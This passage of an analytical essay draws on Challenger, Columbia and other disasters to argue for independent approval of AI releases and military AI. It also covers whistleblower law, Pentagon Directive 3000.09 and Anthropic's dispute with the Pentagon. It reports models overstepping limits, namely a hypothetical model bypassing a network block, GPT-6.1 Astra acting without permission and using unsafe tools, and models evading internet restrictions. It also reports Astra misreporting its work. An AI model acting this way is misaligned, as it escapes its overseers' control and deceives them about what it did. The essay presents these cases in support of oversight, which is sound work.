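| Thiokol's engineers | Worked on the boosters | All of it; Boisjoly and Thompson still opposed the launch |
| Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz | NASA's booster manager and his superior | The advice and its reversal, but not the private argument |
| William Lucas | Director of the Marshall centre, outside the chain of approval | Some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold, and everyone now agreed to launch |
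| Arnold Aldrich | Manager of the whole shuttle programme | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight | Nothing |

Reinartz told the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter higher. At about 11:30 that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, the programme manager, to tell him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They didn't mention the seals or the risk to the seven people on board. Mulloy explained that NASA's launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area but set no limit on the temperature of the joints, so he thought his own level could settle the question of the seals.

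Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing everyone aboard.

### The flights nobody counted

During the call, somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Somebody else pointed out that gas had also blown past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Both sides were looking only at the flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at between 53°F and 75°F and showed no obvious relationship between temperature and damage. The Presidential Commission found one when it included the flights without damage.

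| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. This overstates the case a little, because somebody chose the cutoff for the coldest flights after seeing the results. It was still a much better argument than Boisjoly's photographs. Anyone with the flight records could have made it in ten minutes, but nobody at Thiokol or NASA had, and the engineers had only an afternoon to prepare.

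Ardley's engineers have the same problem if they record only the times Larch misbehaved. To persuade a sceptic, they also need the runs in which it behaved, so they can look for what the bad runs have in common.

### Misconduct or habit

The seals had been failing in small ways for years. The original designers did not expect hot gas to erode the O-rings. When it did, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA kept flying on that narrow margin. In 1985 a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum in the latest analysis. Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint, which is a formal instruction to resolve a problem before flying, but he waived it for every flight that followed.

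Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page briefing pointed out that low temperatures made leaks more likely. Before it reached the top review, managers cut it to a one-page chart that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature. In July Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that they might lose a flight, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because managers took each safe return as a reason to worry less about the next flight.

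The Commission concluded that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol had reversed its advice to please a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from much the same view because she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she chose to study what seemed to be the three most controversial violations of NASA's rules, then discovered in the thirteenth month that the rules had allowed all three. She dropped her hypothesis and eventually concluded that the accident was a mistake by people who were following their organisation's procedures.

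Vaughan calls the process behind it the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find a departure from the design, analyse it, apply a fix and fly again. After enough safe flights the departure seems normal, although nobody decided to lower the standard. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers' repeated repairs with heat-resistant putty seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

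If managers broke the rules knowingly, stiffer penalties might prevent another Challenger. If Vaughan is right, honest managers would do the same thing again, and the remedy is to bring in someone who has not spent years getting used to the problem. Her explanation seems to me-

and the testimony bears this out-stronger for the years before the launch than for the last night. Mulloy imposed the constraint openly and raised erosion at earlier reviews, which is not how people behave when they are hiding something. But NASA's procedures did require managers to report launch constraints to the programme manager, and nobody did. Habit also does little to explain why Thiokol's managers changed their minds in half an hour, just after their customer had complained.

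### The R-16 explosion

Aldrich and Moore were too far from the argument to hear it, but Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin was standing next to the rocket. Nedelin commanded the Soviet Union's strategic missiles, and in 1960 he chaired the state commission for the first launch of the R-16, a new intercontinental missile. The designer Boris Chertok recalled that the work was ahead of schedule for a launch in July 1961, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*. Nedelin cut about eight months from that schedule by deciding to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

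The R-16 burned two liquids that ignite on contact. Crews at the Baikonur launch site found faults after fuelling the missile and kept working on it without draining it. On 24 October the commission's members gathered at a viewing terrace 800 metres from the pad. When they heard of another 30-minute delay, Nedelin demanded that someone drive him to the pad "to figure out what's going on", according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Eyewitnesses remembered the Kremlin calling at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly.

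Some 250 people were close to the missile that evening when a series of errors, including a wrongly set switch, started the second-stage engine. Its flame burned into the full tanks below. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Nedelin and nearly 100 others died, while The Space Review gives estimates from 60 to 150, because the fire destroyed too much for anyone to be sure. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet public did not learn the truth until 1989.

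Better communication does little good when the person who authorizes the launch is also the one rushing it. The chief designer of the control system was in a bus on the same pad, only a few metres from Nedelin. But Nedelin had set the deadline himself, and his presence probably made it harder for anyone junior to leave or call a halt.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the atomic bomb settled their most alarming safety question among themselves. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting Robert Oppenheimer led in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released enough heat to make neighbouring nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

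Oppenheimer went to Arthur Compton with the question of whether an atomic bomb could explode the air or the sea. Compton later wrote that they agreed never to build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not. Hans Bethe soon found errors in Teller's assumptions. A reaction would spread only if it produced heat faster than the hot air lost it as radiation, and the physicists calculated that the losses would be greater at any temperature.

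They went ahead with the first test, called Trinity, on 16 July 1945. The evening before, Enrico Fermi annoyed General Groves by offering to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The surviving minutes of the Interim Committee record no discussion of this risk. Teller and two colleagues did not write up the full calculation until 1946. They concluded that ignition was unlikely at any temperature, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

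Much of this process was admirable. A member of the team raised the worst possibility early, a capable colleague attacked it, and the leaders agreed that the builders had to show the bomb wouldn't cause it. Stimson could not have checked the physics himself. But the people who most wanted to build the bomb decided how sure they needed to be on behalf of everyone else on Earth. Physicists from the same laboratory later overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium when they calculated the power of the bomb for the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

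An AI developer's engineers may likewise be the only people who can answer a question about their model. They could still show their work to a second group that didn't build the model, and tell the launch authority how much doubt is left.

### Who has to prove what

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. On 27 January his team found itself trying to prove that the boosters would fail. The team couldn't, because damaged seals had held on every earlier flight. Boisjoly remembered a colleague describing the meeting the same way.

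The reversal happened again the next morning. Ice covered much of the launch pad, and Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. Rockwell's managers thought they had advised against launching, but NASA's managers took this as an ordinary caveat. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and concluded that the ice did not cause the accident. It also criticised NASA for appearing to ask a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

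When the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for a new AI model, the side with the burden of proof loses. Putting that burden on the people who want to launch has an obvious drawback, because nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe. Mulloy's complaint also had some merit, because Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit the night before a launch, and he feared it might ground the shuttle for months.

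Developers can avoid much of this by writing down what counts as enough evidence before anyone sets a launch date. Before training Larch, Ardley could have decided that a model that got around a network block would get no new users until someone explained how it did so or added a barrier that would work even if the model misbehaved. Its head of research would then have needed a signed formal exception to give Larch to 600 people. At the final meeting, the chair should also ask each expert for a yes or a no, so that nobody takes "cannot assure" as either.

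### A separate technical authority

Mulloy imposed the launch constraint and also had the power to waive it. After the accident, Aldrich described five failures of communication or organisation behind the launch decision, and the Presidential Commission linked four of them to faults in the safety programme. The Commission recommended that NASA set up a safety office independent of its programmes, whose head would report directly to the administrator, and NASA did so.

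Seventeen years later, in 2003, foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia at launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Investigators found a broken safety culture similar to the one before Challenger, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The safety office had not prevented that. This time the investigators asked for a technical authority with complete control over specifications and waivers, according to Spaceflight Now's summary. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, told reporters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes it recommended.

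At an AI developer, such an authority would control the test thresholds and the rules for containing a model, and a product team would have to ask it for any exception. It would need its own testers and access to the model. Without them, it would gradually come to know less about the system and rely on the product team's slides.

Similarly, a safety committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release, under arrangements the company made in 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a university professor and not an OpenAI employee. But directors with other jobs depend on staff to tell them what is wrong, as Moore did in 1986.

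### Written dissent and direct access

After Columbia, NASA also changed how its staff can object to decisions. An engineer may agree, disagree but support the decision, or dissent formally. If she dissents, both sides write down the facts and their positions and take them to the next level of management, and if necessary up to the administrator.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that they were "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam might come loose again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to their objections but launched anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that this protected the crew and did not appeal. The flight's success doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as earlier flights hadn't proved the O-rings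 safe, but he accepted the risk knowingly and openly.

Writing an objection down is not enough if it goes to the wrong person. Boisjoly and Ebeling wrote theirs down months before the launch, but the memos stayed within Thiokol's management. Ebeling had also wanted to stop shipping motors until someone fixed the seals. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

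A developer could require whoever approves a launch to read every formal dissent unedited and reply in writing. Its lawyers might reasonably object that a plaintiff could use these records against the company after an accident, and some companies would respond to that risk by discouraging dissent. A government that wants these records might have to promise that the existence of a dissent will not count against a developer that answered it seriously.

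Few people will use a right to speak directly to the launch authority if it means going over the heads of both their employer and its biggest customer at midnight. NASA had asked everyone involved to contact Aldrich or Moore with any objection about the weather, but Rockwell did not call after the morning meeting. Boisjoly thought he had done all he could, and believed that managers had the right to decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing with NASA's managers late that night, until they told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his views as advice.

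It would work better if the launch authority asked the engineers directly. Before approving a release, Ardley's chief executive could telephone three engineers chosen by their colleagues, without their managers on the line, and ask each whether to go ahead and what would change their mind. The calls would take him half an hour. If Moore had done this in 1986, he would have heard the engineers' concerns about the seals.

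### What whistleblower law protects

An engineer who cannot persuade the launch authority may want to go to the government. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, but a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this point in an open letter in June 2024. A month earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat.

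Since January 2026, California's frontier-model law has gone further by protecting employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter.

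These rules would probably not have helped Ardley's engineers. The protection for warnings about danger covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the two engineers may have been ordinary developers. They had also seen one unexplained failure, which is hard to present as a specific danger of 50 deaths. The directors receive reports only quarterly, so if the engineers had used the anonymous channel in April, just after one report, the next might not have arrived until July, a month after the public release.

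Europe's whistleblower rules protect more people, but for a different kind of report. Since August 2026 they have covered anyone who learns through work of a breach of the AI Act and reports it. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers nationally, including when they report security vulnerabilities.

Government testers need protection as well, because officials can soften their findings. Most federal employees may disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety if the information isn't classified. Separate rules protect NSA staff, mainly when they go to a superior, an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress. An NSA analyst who thought her director had approved Larch too easily could not safely tell the public, or even the hospitals.

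Some employees resign and speak out. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, left with a public letter saying that the world was in peril. He described pressure to set aside what matters most but did not identify a dangerous model. Such a letter may influence legislators, but it is too general for a launch authority to act on. Employees leave out details partly because giving them may breach a duty of confidentiality.

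### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had flagged problems during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The company had planned to release the model in October and put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Most of what outsiders know comes from an interview that OpenAI's Saachi Jain gave to the Wall Street Journal.

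Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It had improved in that it gave up less easily when a task became hard. This may be related to its faults, since a persistent model is also more likely to push past a limit. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain spoke of a trade-off.

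OpenAI's researchers had an advantage over Boisjoly, who could not quantify his concern. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the new model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name publicly. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that it had to meet a standard before release, so the researchers did not have to prove that it would cause harm. The timing also helped, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and a release that went wrong in October would have been very hard to defend.

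None of these accounts identifies who made the final decision, or whether anyone argued for launching. The public is also more likely to hear about a warning that succeeds than one that a manager dismissed, so a single success reveals little about how often OpenAI's staff get their way. Even a clear warning can take time to have an effect. Mint reports that on 20 September a monitoring system alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes that a different model had got around its internet restrictions during training, but that OpenAI took roughly two and a half hours to stop the run.

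A standard based on the previous model can also drift, as NASA's limit on erosion did. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. When GPT-6.1 failed its comparison with Astra, Astra was already worse than its predecessors in at least one respect. If OpenAI had published a fixed limit before it trained either model, outsiders could check whether it was still keeping to that limit.

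## How armed forces approve the first use of an AI system

The army command that wanted Larch in September needed trials, a defence official's approval and permission to put the model on its network. It did not need senior review, the strictest approval the Pentagon has for new AI systems, because a program that sorts drone footage is not a weapon. If the command later let Larch choose targets for an armed drone, it would probably need signatures from some of the department's most senior officials.

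Directive 3000.09 specifies which systems need those signatures. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is an internal order that binds the armed forces, but a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that circles a valley and attacks any tank it recognises is autonomous. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that steers itself towards a ship chosen by an officer, engages only targets that an operator has selected.

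The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban that drone or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment in advance, by choosing the valley, the hours and the type of target. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition.

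Autonomous weapons need senior review unless they fall under an exemption. The exempt weapons are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle from sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels from such objects, which the Pentagon added in 2023;
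- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The directive also leaves out mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and anything that is not a weapon system. An AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks by itself would therefore not need senior review, although the military approves cyber operations separately.

Some weapons that are exempt from senior review can be dangerous. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot. Patriot batteries defend fixed positions under an operator's supervision, so a new weapon of the same kind could be exempt today.

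### What the officials must see

The Congressional Research Service lists the officials who must approve a system at each of the two stages of senior review, and the directive specifies what they must verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for policy; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
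| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that trained people can exercise it |
| Failures | The design limits the chance and consequences of unintended attacks or loss of control | Safeguards against these failures are in place |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Results that are good enough, given what a failure could do |
| Operators | No separate requirement | Training is ready, and operators can understand the system and switch its functions on and off |
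| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

All three officials must sign, so any one of them can stop a weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering is Emil Michael, who also belongs to Clayton's Super Intelligence Force and is responsible for spreading AI through the department.

A working group from the policy, research, acquisition, testing and legal offices advises the senior officials. According to DefenseScoop (2023), it also advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs senior review. A mistake in that decision could matter more than one in the review itself, because a weapon wrongly classified as semi-autonomous would never reach the senior officials.

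The first review can also come late. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, explained that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which Breaking Defense (2023) describes as lab work, early prototypes and field experiments. Engineers need room to try ideas that may fail, but soldiers may have used a prototype for months, and may want to keep it, by the time anyone asks for permission to develop it.

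The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. Some exception seems reasonable, because an army under attack by a new kind of drone can't wait a year for a defence. But the deputy secretary decides what is urgent, and a wartime department could call many weapons urgent. Congress now requires regular reports on approvals and waivers until the end of 2029.

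Few autonomous weapons seem to have gone through the Pentagon's senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In 2022 CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reported that no part of the department had tried to get approval, and took this as evidence of how demanding the review was. Under the 2012 policy, sponsors had to meet 11 requirements and provide considerable evidence for each. The lack of requests could also mean that sponsors designed or described their weapons to stay exempt from review.

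Just Security, an online forum on national security law, pointed out in July 2026 that some weapons fielded as semi-autonomous can now operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy restrict them. A weapon designed with an autonomous mode shouldn't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, even if its operators promise not to use that mode. But if a later software update adds the autonomous behaviour, officials may not notice that the weapon has changed category.

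### The text in force in late 2026

Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update the 2023 directive, but the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have updated the directive privately. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that the department approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Congress should at least know about any change to the directive, because a 2023 statute requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

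The White House also ordered an annual review of the directive to keep it current with AI. Officials can use the reviews to correct outdated definitions, but frequent revisions also give each administration and secretary regular chances to relax the rules.

The department's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January, made speed the priority but did not amend the directive. It told officials to make the newest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and gave a team the power to waive requirements not set by statute. Senior review is required only by department policy, so the team might claim the power to waive it, although the directive reserves waivers to the deputy secretary. The strategy also argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully do what their users intend.

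The department is similarly impatient about drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and according to the memo, he can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. A commander who can demand drones and buy them would have a strong interest in how the working group classifies them.

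### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states studying, developing, buying or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid it in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974.

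A military lawyer checks whether the weapon is banned by a specific rule, such as the one against lasers designed to blind people. The lawyer also checks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at a military target. These questions suit a rifle, which behaves much the same everywhere, but software that recognises targets can be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another.

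Suppose that a drone correctly recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for military ones. In a desert with 80 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, it would flag 76 military trucks and probably no civilian ones. Near a city with 20 military trucks and 980 civilian ones, the same software would flag 19 military trucks and about 20 civilian ones, so more than half of the trucks it attacked would be civilian. A lawyer's approval of the drone would therefore mean little unless it specified where troops may use it.

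Even after a legal review, the commander must judge whether each attack is lawful, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If the developer retrains the software, the lawyer's figures may no longer apply. The directive requires new testing after changes to how a system operates, such as those from machine learning, but somebody has to notice the change and send the system back.

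### Operational testing

Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specifications, and are run by engineers. Operational tests have ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions, preferably against people who are trying to make it fail. American law normally bars a major weapons programme from full production until operational testing is complete. The Pentagon's independent testing director reports on whether the system works, but cannot forbid its use.

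That director's office had already lost most of its staff. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while a Senate bill would require it to check autonomous weapons as well. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found weaknesses in the department's testing policies. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the policies did not fully follow good practice on involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' opinions as the work goes on, all of which are necessary for a model that changes every few months.

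The auditors then surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is building, including tools that identify battlefield targets. Six officials had identified risks in operational use, and four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, it is harder to withdraw a system that starts to fail. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

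The division that teaches staff about these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

### Permission to run on a classified network

Software also needs an authorisation to operate before it can run on a military network. The responsible team documents its design and security controls, assessors test them, and an authorising official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For a model on a secret network, that official will want to know where prompts go, who can read the logs and whether the supplier can reach the system.

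A September 2026 Pentagon instruction on AI programming tools is an example of this approach. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers who write proprietary software may use only AI services that have passed formal cybersecurity approval. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. They must record which models and versions they used, which would help anyone investigating a later failure.

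These are sensible rules for keeping secrets and catching bad code, but network permission covers only part of the risk. An authorising official could correctly conclude that Larch will not leak a target list, yet not know whether the list is any good. Departments also try to reuse one another's authorisations to avoid repeating paperwork. An office that selects targets might therefore receive a model approved for drafting memos, with no fresh review of the new use.

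### How a model that advises on targets avoids weapons review

Suppose the army first uses Larch to discard drone footage in which nothing happens. After a month Larch also marks vehicles, and soon it ranks them by how likely they are to be military. Eventually it recommends which vehicle to strike and with what weapon, and an officer clicks to approve. Larch never becomes an autonomous weapon under the directive, because it doesn't fire the weapon and the officer selects the target.

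The officer may exercise less judgment over each target as the work speeds up. If Larch proposes 80 targets in an eight-hour shift, the officer has an average of six minutes for each. At 800 targets, the officer has 36 seconds, too little to watch much footage or ask a colleague. People also tend to trust a system that has usually been right. The directive's requirements would be the same for both shifts.

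CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software used in the steps from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring Larch under review, but taken literally it might also cover maps, messaging tools and hundreds of other programs, too many for four senior officials to examine. A narrower rule could require review when software begins to nominate or rank targets, and again when its users have too little time to check what it proposes. Officials would have to measure that time in trials, because a manual may overstate it.

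The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous ones, according to NDTV. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Even if this is accurate, Directive 3000.09 does not require the practice to continue.

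Britain's main rule for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (2024), is broader and covers AI throughout defence, including tools that are not weapons. Each major part of the defence ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need more senior approval. A British version of Larch would therefore need an AI review even if it only sorted footage. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must also review new methods of warfare, which could include choosing targets with software.

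British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase hardly clearer than the American wording. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The Ministry of Defence does not publish its individual legal reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether its broader rules catch more problems.

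### The Anthropic dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's Claude was already available on classified networks, and the company's terms prohibited certain uses. Hegseth's January order later required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

Anthropic was willing to drop most restrictions, but it would not let the department use Claude to run fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human oversight, and offered to help with research to improve them. He did not oppose such weapons in principle. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and a model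 could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. They objected to a company deciding which lawful missions it would support, and argued that an elected president and the officials under him should decide. They warned that if every supplier added its own rules, a commander might have to check a contract during an emergency, or discover that a model would not help because its developer had interpreted a vague phrase differently. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular military operation and that its two limits had not obstructed any mission it knew of.

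Late in February, Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to accept. Officials threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to obtain Claude on their terms. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some of them six months to switch. Hegseth announced the designation the same day, and the department formalised it early in March.

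Congress wrote the supply-chain law to address a different danger, that of an adversary sabotaging a product or hiding something in it. Anthropic's designation prevented defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth had claimed more broadly that companies working with the military could do no business with Anthropic at all. Liang describes the Pentagon's actions as unprecedented and coercive. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

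OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the night of 27 February. The contract allows all lawful purposes. It also refers to Directive 3000.09 and rules out using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than it sounds because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI argued that running its models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared employees involved, provided other protections. By early May, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had also agreed to supply classified networks.

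The department had therefore largely replaced the supplier that refused. One company's contractual limit has little effect on a government that can buy a similar model elsewhere or download an open-weight one. But the refusal made the department publicly defend a policy that few people outside it had heard of.

### Supplier, commander or legislature

Different people should decide on Anthropic's two limits. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question that its developer knows a great deal about. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what their products cannot safely do, and a developer should likewise be able to warn the officials who review a weapon, and refuse to sell a model for a use it considers unsafe. Whether the government should assemble files on its own citizens is a political question, and a company has no special authority to settle it. Anthropic's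 best argument for setting the second limit anyway was that nobody else was settling the question, because Congress had left the relevant law largely unchanged.

A supplier's refusal before a contract is signed is much less dangerous than a shutdown during a battle. The June memorandum protects troops from such shutdowns by banning them. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that it leaves accountability for AI within the military chain of command. EPIC, a privacy group, doubts in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties amount to much.

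Commanders know the mission and must answer for the attack, so they should decide whether to use an approved system that day. But they are poorly placed to discover that its training data included no snowy conditions, or that last week's update raised its confidence scores. The phrase "any lawful use" gives the department more freedom than it appears to, because no American statute imposes a general ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the department's own lawyers decide many of the unclear cases.

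A legislature can set limits that outlast one secretary or contract. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its June draft of the annual defence authorisation act. According to Liang, the text would write the existing weapons review into law. Operators would need ways to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record why it selected a target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a related provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

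The House version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, partly because of disputes over spending and Iran. Until Congress acts, the Pentagon still uses these weapons, writes the review and decides when to waive it.

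### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to setting a fixed limit on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American president alone can order their use. Officers verify that the order is authentic, and crews carry it out under procedures that require at least two people to act together, but no one else has to agree that the order is right. Requiring human control therefore keeps the decision from a machine but can still leave it to one person.

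In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Britain promised that year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action.

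The written American rule is less secure than this agreement suggests. Biden's 2024 guidance on national-security AI prohibited agencies from removing the human from these decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded that guidance, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. A classified annex may cover them, and nothing public indicates that the administration wants a machine to launch a missile. But a policy statement is easier to set aside than a prohibition. The Senate committee's bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

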